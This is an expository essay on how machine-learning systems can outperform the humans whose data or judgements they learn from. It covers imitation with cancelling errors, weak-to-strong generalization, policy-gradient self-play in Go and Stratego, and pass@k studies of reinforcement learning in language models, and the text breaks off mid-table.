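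A model can outperform the people it imitates when their errors cancel out, as already seen in chess. This requires experts who cover the same questions and make unrelated mistakes. In one test, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, such as confusing one place or person with another. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained on the writings of 100 such experts. It got over 80 per cent of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer, but its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts when it sampled answers at a temperature of 1. The number of experts matters because, with only five, there is about a one in three chance that nobody knows a given fact. With 100, about 20 people know it, and the other 80 are split among many wrong answers.

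A system can also outperform the people it imitates by relying more on specialists in their own subjects. People often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know, which makes a majority vote fail, but they may also write less about those subjects. Suppose that half the questions are about law and half about cryptography. A lawyer is right about 90 per cent of the legal questions and 10 per cent of the others, and a cryptographer is the reverse, so each scores 50 per cent overall. If they write equal amounts about both subjects, a perfect imitator also scores 50 per cent. If each instead writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, the imitator scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. It does so at a temperature of 1, without voting, because most of the text on each subject comes from the expert in it.

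For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question and g is the expert's share of the text about it. In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes more about it. This isn't always enough. If the lawyer were also right about 80 per cent of the cryptography, the condition would still hold, but the imitator would score 81 per cent and the lawyer 85.

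In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas, gave each expert knowledge of some of them, and varied how strictly experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, experts never wrote about areas they knew nothing about. At the loosest, they wrote down a fifth of the facts in those areas and got them wrong. When there were enough experts and they kept strictly to what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even if each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. The web probably falls between the two settings, and where it falls will vary by subject. For example, a great many people write about diets without having studied them, which few do with cryptography.

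Sometimes a model can answer a question only by combining facts from several sources. One expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government of Galadron Abyss, but neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. For this test Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with 1 billion parameters, on the single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step facts where one expert knew both halves. On two-step facts that no expert knew, the model scored 34 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing the most common name of the right type. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent. It scored over 60 per cent when it first wrote down the intermediate step, which in this example is the name of the place.

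The route depends on combining facts being simpler for the model than memorising combinations. A table of two-step facts needs an entry for every example in the training data, while a rule that looks up one fact and then another needs an entry only for each single fact, plus a fixed amount of space for the rule itself. Once there are enough two-step examples, the rule is the simpler way to fit them, and it also works on new cases. Here there were 80,000 two-step examples and only 54,500 single facts, so the rule was already simpler unless it took up a lot of space itself. The model still got about two thirds of the new cases wrong. Evidently, either its bias towards simple solutions was weaker than the argument requires, or the rule was hard to learn in training.

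Writing down the intermediate step helps because it splits a question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could. A model that reasons at length in this way could reach conclusions far from those in its sources, using only steps it learned from them. But the rule for combining facts was in the training examples from the start, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

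### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that training on human text rewards abilities the text's authors never had, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author wrote one line by multiplying 89 by 97 and putting the answer, 8,633, in front. A model that has read only as far as 8,633 has to factor it to predict the rest of the line, and factoring is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are long.

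More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists learn a result by running the experiment, but a model that reads the methods section of their paper has to predict it. A writer may spend a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Predicting somebody's mistakes can also be demanding, because it helps to understand both the subject and the person. A predictor that can do this needn't be prone to the same mistakes, just as a chess grandmaster could convincingly imitate a beginner and still play better than one.

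*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds a historical example. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, but he never found the laws of planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data. An AI trained only on texts from before 1601 and asked to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more accurately it could work out where Mars was going to be, so gradient descent would strengthen any part of the network that helped with this. Brahe's ignorance of the laws would make no difference, because his entries depended on where Mars was.

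One critic of Yudkowsky accepts that the training objective sets no ceiling at human level, but disputes the conclusions he draws from this. Yudkowsky had said that the models' task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. The critic points out that people make predictions too. A brain constantly predicts what its senses will detect, and doing that perfectly would also be unlimited in difficulty. The physicists who found the Higgs boson had to predict the output of a very complicated detector. So models and people differ in the data they receive, how they are built and how much computation they can use, rather than in how difficult their task is in principle.

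The critic also thinks that a perfect score is a poor guide to what a real system will learn. Some people would love to predict lottery numbers but can't. A model with limited capacity would waste it by trying to predict random slips. The most efficient way to predict systematic errors may be to copy the thinking that produced them, in which case the model could end up thinking rather like a person. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that human abilities are not enough to do the model's task well, so nobody can assume that a model trained on human text will be no smarter than the people who wrote it.

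The narrower claim is sound, because nothing makes gradient descent stop at human level, but it doesn't show that any particular network will exceed that level. The supplement treats whether current designs and data are enough as a separate question, and mentions language models that were trained on the paths of orbiting bodies but failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Its main text, drafted in early 2025, says that language models could not quite outperform the people they learned from. A later note adds that AIs have since done new mathematics and outperformed mathematicians in some ways. But developers now usually train such models on outcomes as well as prediction, so these results don't show how far prediction alone can go.

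A model can also have an ability without using it. Even if it could predict the position of Mars better than any astronomer, it would continue a schoolchild's confused essay with more confusion, because that is the best prediction of what comes next. Developers bring out the ability with further training on labelled examples, but whoever writes the labels may be worse at the task than the model.

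### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Researchers at OpenAI studied this situation by using a small model in place of the human. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a weak model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers. They summarised the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

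(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the comparison model 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the comparison model. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60 and recover none of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Learning from a weaker model worked much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what developers use reward models for in training.

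Burns and colleagues prefer the explanation that the weak labels teach the student very little and mainly indicate which of its existing abilities to use. Suppose that the supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative but misclassifies sarcastic ones. The student learned in pretraining to distinguish praise from criticism, including the sarcastic kind, and using that distinction is the quickest way to fit most of the labels. To fit the rest, it would also have to learn the supervisor's pattern of errors. It might do so with enough training, so stopping early can help.

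This also explains how a student model can outscore the teacher it learns from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student that scores 60 per cent, learns from a teacher that scores 70, and ends up at 75. It attributes the gain to differences in what the two have learned. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88 per cent of the questions, which leaves room for the student to reach 75.

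Theorists have found several other mechanisms in simplified models. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can correct a teacher that has fitted the noise in its own data, if the student's training penalises complicated solutions more heavily than the teacher's did. They also show that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and the hard ones from its own pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats the process as drawing out knowledge that the student already has. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) identifies one case where the student improves on its teacher only if the number of teacher labels falls within a certain range, so that too many can do harm, and another where more labels help as long as the student is large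 enough.

If students outperform their supervisors by using knowledge they already have from pretraining, a student with little pretraining should not outperform its supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with saved copies of two language models from different points in their pretraining, 154 of one and 317 of the other. The models, each with about 7 billion parameters, were trained by 1-billion-parameter supervisors to judge which chatbot answers were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of one model, did no better than their supervisors. Later copies outperformed their supervisors, but performance eventually levelled off with more pretraining. In simulations, students that trained for too long drifted back towards their supervisor's errors. Yao and colleagues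 acknowledge that students can outperform their supervisors without pretraining in some mathematical models, but their evidence from language models supports the idea that most of the knowledge comes from pretraining.

These students may not have achieved transcendence in the strict sense. They outperform the supervisor that labelled their examples, but they also learned from the people who wrote their pretraining text, many of whom could do the tasks well.

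Knowing which of a supervisor's labels to trust makes them more useful. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether its answer was correct, and kept only the highest-scoring labels. One teacher solved only 6.9 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, but it labelled a large pool of them, and about 95 per cent of the labels that passed the filter were correct. A student with 14 billion parameters then achieved the following results.

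| What the student learned from | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels from the teacher | 38.1% |
| The same number of correct answers | 39.9% |
| Filtered labels from the teacher | 44.1% |
| Filtered labels, with each student teaching a larger one | 48.2% |

Filtered labels from a very poor player were better training material than the official solutions, partly because some of the "wrong" moves that passed the filter were stronger than the official ones, according to Stockfish. But when Uzunoğlu and colleagues restored the official moves for the selected puzzles, the score only fell from 44.1 to 43.6 per cent, so most of the benefit came from which puzzles the filter selected. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, although a random selection of equally easy ones didn't help a student of this size. The result also depends on the models. In another model family, a 13-billion-parameter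 student scored 41.5 per cent with filtered labels and 54.5 per cent with correct answers. The filter also has to learn from some examples with known answers, so the method still needs a more reliable source of answers than the poor player.

AI agents have since found methods that recover almost the whole gap in one setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days. Several of their methods used the student's existing knowledge to check the teacher. One kept a label if the student's internal representation of the example was close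 to those of others with the same label. The agents could check their scores on the test data as often as they liked, which probably inflated the 0.97. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human supervisors may have a harder time than these small models. First, the strong models had read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, so the ability was probably easy to elicit. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit. Second, the strong models had little reason to learn the mistakes small language models make, whereas future systems will have read an enormous amount of human writing, including its mistakes. If Yudkowsky is right that this teaches them to predict human error, they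 will easily learn their supervisors' mistakes along with the task.

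## How learning from outcomes removes the human example as a limit

Suppose that a game offers a choice between two moves. Move A wins 50 per cent of the time and move B wins 60 per cent, but people choose A nine times out of ten, perhaps because B looks odd. A system that imitates them perfectly wins

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 51%

of its games. A low temperature, which helped the chess models that learned from weak players, makes things slightly worse here. The most common move is A, and a system that always plays A wins 50 per cent. A system that trains on wins instead ends up playing B and wins 60 per cent. Nobody has to show it that B is better. It only has to try B now and then and get a point for each win.

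### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning, as in the thermostat example, is a cycle of trying actions, scoring them and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Policy-gradient methods, which came into use for decision-making in the 1990s according to MIT News, turn this cycle into a formula:

∇J(θ) = average of [r × ∇ log π(a)]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J for its average reward, a for the action, π(a) for the probability that the policy gave it, and r for the reward that followed. The gradient ∇ log π(a) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely. Each action that the system tries contributes a step in that direction, scaled by its reward, and training moves the parameters by the average of these steps.

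The two moves need only one parameter, u. Let the probability of playing B be 1/(1 + e^−u), so that raising u makes B more likely. A win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. If the policy starts with the human habit of playing B 10 per cent of the time, the formula makes each win with B push u up by 0.9 and each win with A push it down by 0.1. The average push per game is

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.054 − 0.045 = 0.009

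The policy wins with A far more often, but each win with B produces an update nine times as large, which exactly offsets how rarely the policy plays B. The net change favours B because B has the higher win rate. With a step size of 1, the policy plays B half the time after about 133 average steps and 90 per cent of the time after about 266. The human preference for A affects the starting policy and the training time, but not the final policy.

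The formula uses the slopes of the policy, which the computer can calculate, and not those of the game, so the method works even when nobody can write down how an action leads to a reward.

Single games are noisy, so programmers usually subtract the expected reward from r. The difference, called the advantage, is positive when an action turned out better than expected. If the expected win rate is 51 per cent, a win counts as 0.49 and a loss as −0.51. The average push stays the same, because the amounts subtracted for A and B cancel out, but in this example the variance of the pushes falls by more than half.

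A game may have hundreds of moves but only one result. The simplest version of the method gives that result to every move, so a blunder in a won game becomes more likely. Over enough games, blunders turn up more often in losses than in wins, so training makes them less likely on average. To speed this up, many systems train a second output, called a value, to estimate the chance of winning from each position. A move that raises the estimate then gets credit before the game is over.

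### Playing against copies

B's win rate depends on the opponent. A beginner who plays a world champion loses with either move and learns nothing about which is better. In Elo ratings, which measure players by their results against each other, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of the time, while a player 2,000 points behind should win about one game in 100,000. With a gap that large, nearly every game has the same result, so nearly every advantage is close to zero.

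In self-play, the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the system. Copies win about half their games against each other, the win rate at which results vary most. The opponent also improves whenever the system does, whereas a collection of human games stays at the level of the people who played them. Each game of self-play also produces two sets of moves to learn from.

Learning from outcomes can be enough to exceed human performance without much else. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the situation. They used a plain policy gradient and a reward that depended only on whether the program won or lost. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. It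 also beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

A program that learns by playing copies of itself also improves against only one kind of opponent. The copies miss the same strategies it does, and people have since found strategies that beat very strong Go programs.

### AlphaGo Zero and its search

The best-known self-play system is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning first from human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play with only the rules. It combined a neural network with a look-ahead search, and each improved the other (Silver et al., 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*).

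For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a value, v, which predicts the winner. The search then explores possible continuations, guided by these outputs, and produces new move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves. The program picks its move from π. When the game ends, the result z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training adjusts the network to reduce

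(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pushes the predicted winner towards the actual one. The second is the cross-entropy loss from imitation learning, and it pushes the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The last term discourages very large parameters.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5 per cent, but the search finds that the move captures a large group of stones ten turns later and raises the probability to 60 per cent. Training then moves the network's estimate towards 60 per cent. When a similar position comes up again, the search considers that move from the start and can use its time to look further ahead.

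AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitation. A perfect imitator can only equal its source, but AlphaGo Zero's network imitated a search that used the network itself, so the search became stronger each time the network caught up. Training on the results of finished games kept the process tied to winning, because if the search lost by relying on bad predictions, this training would correct them.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it used the basic concepts of Go, and after 36 it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. At 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. During training it discovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. With 40 days of training it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that played Lee.

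The network surpassed top professionals only when combined with search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives the network's rating without search as 3,055, while top professionals are typically rated at about 3,600 to 3,800. Giving the system time to search before each move added more than 2,000 points.

To compare self-play with learning from human examples, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play network, which had trained on the outcomes of games, was better at predicting who would win. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the resulting program more than 500 Elo points ahead. The self-play program overtook the other within the first 24 hours of training, according to a passage of the paper that Axios quotes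 in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

*Neural Networks for Chess* attributes the lower agreement to the self-play network avoiding the experts' inferior moves, but that is probably only part of the explanation. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human moves with those of Leela, a chess program that learns by self-play. One strong version matched 40 per cent of players' moves at each of three ratings, 1100, 1500 and 1900. If human mistakes were the only cause of disagreement, it should have agreed more with the better players. Chess positions often have several good moves, and learning only from results does not steer a program towards the one that people prefer.

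A system that learns from results can still arrive at human ideas. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, discovered each of the most common human chess openings during self-play. It then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Because AlphaZero found the openings independently, its use of them is better evidence that they are sound than their popularity among human players.

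These programs needed far more practice than people do. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Axios that AlphaGo Zero played roughly 5 million games before beating AlphaGo, vastly more than Lee Sedol had played to become a champion. At ten games a day, a person would need almost 1,400 years to play that many. Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring intelligence by learning speed, which could reasonably rank Lee above AlphaGo Zero, at least if speed is measured in games rather than days.

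### Ataraxos and hidden information

Go and chess players can see the whole board. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are until two pieces meet in battle, which reveals both. More than 10³³ arrangements are possible, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the methods that beat people at poker by tracking every possibility do not work in Stratego. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million to train at 2025 prices. At the 2023 world championship, it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

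Hidden information also makes self-play unstable, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a policy plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each. Against a copy, paper wins 40 per cent of the time and loses 30, so training makes paper more likely. Once paper is common, scissors does best, and after that rock does. The policy can keep cycling like this without ever settling on the right strategy, which is to play each move a third of the time. Bluffing in Stratego has the same structure, since opponents soon adapt to a player who only advances strong pieces, and those advances become less effective as threats.

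In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) kept learning stable in their program, Ataraxos, with a penalty that pulled the policy towards random play and a limit on how far each update could move it. Early in training, when the policy was weak, the pull was strong and the updates were large. Both shrank as the policy improved. When the pull weakened too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, then lost its randomness and with it most of its capacity to learn, and often became easy to exploit.

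Otherwise the method is close to the ordinary policy gradient. One network places the pieces at the start, another chooses the moves, and both learn from who wins. They played 163 million games against themselves over a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sokota and colleagues trained the second network only on moves with a large estimated advantage, positive or negative. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to their surprise, made the final program stronger. Straka and colleagues used a similar filter for Generals.io and halved the computation needed for a round. Many researchers had assumed that games with hidden information needed algorithms from game theory, MIT News reported in June 2026 in an article on a study of these general-purpose methods.

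Another network predicts what the hidden pieces are from what a player can see. It trained for four days on self-play games, where the identity of every piece is on record. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network and plays out 1,000 continuations, each up to 40 moves deep, using its own policy for both sides. It averages the estimated chances of winning for each candidate move and raises the probability of the better ones. This amounts to one more step of training for a single position and takes about 1.26 seconds.

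Sokota and colleagues tested how much the search contributes by changing one part at a time.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that guesses hidden pieces as if the opponent had moved at random | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty for departing from the trained policy | 1,733 |

Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) describes the model of hidden pieces as the program's key advantage. The ratings suggest that the model helped, but that most of the program's strength was already in the policy. In Barrage, a quicker form of Stratego, the policy without search beat the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. The last row of the table shows a risk of optimisation, because without the penalty the search found moves that suited the program's own way of playing but worked badly against other opponents.

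In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. The games were spread over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. He knew that the program would not adapt to him. He earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer could learn from each one, but that should have helped him. At the world championship the next month, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

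Its final training run cost less than $8,000 at 2025 rental prices, about a five-hundredth of the cost of DeepNash, and took about a thirtieth as many games. The $8,000 excludes experiments and salaries. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that Nature published the work in its issue of 1 October 2026. The published version adds two card games, the cooperative Hanabi and dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. The same approach beat the best earlier programs at both.

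### Rewards from results and rewards from judges

Strong players found some of Ataraxos's habits strange. It often puts its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and it uses some bluffs that they think far too risky. Training kept these habits because it scored only the result of each game. If a panel of experts had scored the moves one by one, training might have removed them.

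Developers of language models often reward an answer because a person rates it highly, before anyone has acted on it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, call this "human prejudgement". They argue that it puts a ceiling on performance, because the system can't discover a strategy that the judges underrate. They want rewards to come from consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured strength for a new material.

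Suppose judges see only the two moves, not their results, and nine out of ten prefer A. A reward model trained on their preferences will score A higher, so a policy that optimises the score will always play A and win 50 per cent of its games. That is slightly worse than imitation, and further training on the same score can't improve it.

A person can still supply the reward, as long as they are reporting a consequence. Silver and Sutton give the example of someone who says whether a cake was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. The same person may even give opposite scores before and after seeing the result. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, expert commentators were sure that the program's 37th move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to winning. Kahn (2026) points out in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver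 leaves* that human raters might have given such a move a thumbs-down.

The obvious reply is that people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Most people who enjoy a novel couldn't have written it, and a mathematician can check a proof that they would never have found. Judges don't have to be very reliable, either. Suppose that a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and writes two independent answers to each. When exactly one is right, a judge picks it 70 per cent of the time. The chosen answers are then right

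0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.696

or about 70 per cent of the time. If the model learns to do that well on every attempt and the process repeats, it reaches 78 per cent and then 85, although the judge might not have been able to answer any of the questions alone.

This works only while the judge picks the right answer more than half the time. At half, selection does nothing, and below half it makes the model worse. As answers improve, the differences between them may become harder to see, and the judge's accuracy may fall. For moves A and B, the judge's accuracy was only 10 per cent from the beginning. So human judgement still sets a limit, but the limit depends on what people can recognise, and for many kinds of work they can recognise much better work than they can produce.

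Human feedback can take a system beyond existing human knowledge, because someone who checks a new proof and accepts it has rewarded something that nobody knew before. Old texts can also hold undiscovered patterns, as Brahe's records of Mars did. Silver and Sutton therefore sometimes claim too much, as when they write that systems that rely on human feedback can't go beyond what people already know, and that a system trained on the expert answers of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. Their argument is strongest where a judge has to predict consequences that even experts predict badly, as with an unusual move in Go, a new drug or a long-term business plan.

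Silver and Sutton's alternative also leaves people with much to decide. A heart rate is easy to measure, but somebody has to choose it as the reward. They suggest a network that combines such signals to suit a user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture according to how satisfied the user is. The reward therefore still depends on human judgement, but the user is now judging results. Silver and Sutton admit that this approach can't guarantee a reward that matches what people want.

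Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea. Kahn reported in January 2026 that Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a superintelligence that keeps learning and discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself.

### What the method needs

Learning from outcomes takes many trials, so each one has to be quick. Even after 100 games with each of two moves, there is still about a 7 per cent chance that the worse move, A, has the better record. Ataraxos could play 163 million games because its simulator handled about 10 million board changes per second on one chip. At half an hour per game, one pair of human players would need about 9,000 years to play that many. Nobody can simulate a patient or an economy nearly as accurately as a board game, and Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials, for example, will take time however good the AI is. They also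 acknowledge that the earlier generation of self-play systems never moved from simulations to open-ended real-world problems.

The score has to be reliable too, though it can survive random errors. Suppose that a faulty scorer reverses a fifth of all results at random. Move A still appears to win 50 per cent of the time, and B appears to win

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

so training still favours B, but it needs nearly three times as many games to detect the smaller gap. Errors that depend on the move are worse. If the scorer gets every other result right but records a quarter of B's wins as losses, B appears to win only 45 per cent of the time, and training will settle on A. More games would only make it do so more dependably.

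Finally, some of the early attempts have to succeed. If every reward is zero, every term in the policy-gradient formula is zero and the policy doesn't change. Rare successes make learning slow. If people had played B once in a thousand games rather than once in ten, the policy would have needed about 10,000 average steps instead of 133 to play it half the time. Self-play in Go avoids the case where every reward is zero, because even a game between two random players produces a winner. Charles University's *Reinforcement learning*, a web page about training an agent for Generals.io, describes a harder case, in which an agent that moves at random on a full-size board almost never captures the enemy general and so has almost nothing to learn from. The developers therefore first trained the agent to imitate human play, using 16,320 games that involved strong players, selected from 347,000 they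 had downloaded.

Human examples are a useful starting point, and they save time even where they aren't essential. *Neural Networks for Chess* notes that training on expert games produces a strong chess program much sooner than self-play does. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to score them, according to Silver and Sutton. The checker gives a valid proof the same reward whether it is familiar or one that no person would have written.

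Large language models start in a similar way. Pretraining on human text makes them capable enough to solve some problems by chance, and training with rewards can then build on those successes. Researchers disagree about how far beyond the starting model this can take them.

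## Whether training reaches results the starting model could not

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has already earned a reward, so a language model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it. Researchers therefore disagree about whether rewarding models for answers that pass a check gives them new abilities or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

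AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, but self-play always gave it an opponent of its own strength. The difficulty of a mathematics problem does not adjust to the model's ability in this way.

### What pass@k measures

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

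pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k score on a benchmark is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it measures the share of problems the model can solve at all, given many tries and a way to pick out a right answer.

Suppose a test has one algebra problem and one geometry problem. The starting model solves each 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the algebra problem 80 per cent of the time and never solves the geometry problem.

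| Attempts at each problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

Training has made the model 20 times better for a user who asks once, but worse for a user who can check 200 answers automatically, because the model can no longer solve the geometry problem.

No experiment can establish that a model will never solve a problem. After 128 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The starting model in this example can solve both problems, but it would still fail all 128 attempts in about one test out of 13.

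### Starting models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they tested open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. They also tested programming and problems with pictures.

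The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the largest starting model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

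Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23 per cent. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to settle much. The starting models also caught up with the trained models on programming problems, which is more convincing because a program that passes all its tests is almost impossible to write by luck.

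Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the starting model. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the tokens in a text higher probabilities. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the starting model's own more typical solutions. This suggests that the starting model could easily have produced the trained model's solutions, although the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions to each problem from each model.

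A small model that learned by imitating long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its starting model however many attempts each was allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones easier to find. They suggest that longer training, better exploration or many rounds of interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning add new ones too.

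### A few decisions in each solution

The chess models that learned from weak players improved when a low temperature concentrated their choices on the most probable moves. Reinforcement learning may improve reasoning in much the same way. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

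The first test used power sampling, which favours solutions that are probable as a whole, whereas a low temperature favours probable tokens one at a time. Power sampling raised the starting model's accuracy on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while the trained model scored 84.4 per cent. On the AIME it gave no consistent improvement. Making the starting model's already probable solutions more likely therefore didn't reproduce most of the improvement from training.

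In the main experiment, the starting model wrote the solutions, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, a program used the trained model's choice instead. This replaced about 4 per cent of tokens, or roughly 250 in a typical solution. Accuracy rose to 18.4 per cent, an increase equal to 90.5 per cent of the gain from training.

The first token was always borrowed. The trained model tended to begin with "Alright", a word with no mathematical content. Forcing the starting model to begin with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the total gain. The rest of the gain depended on choosing the right token at the right place. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places reduced the starting model's accuracy to 4.5 per cent. In a sample of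 successful solutions, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

With many attempts, the combination solved more problems than either model alone.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model | Starting model with borrowed tokens |
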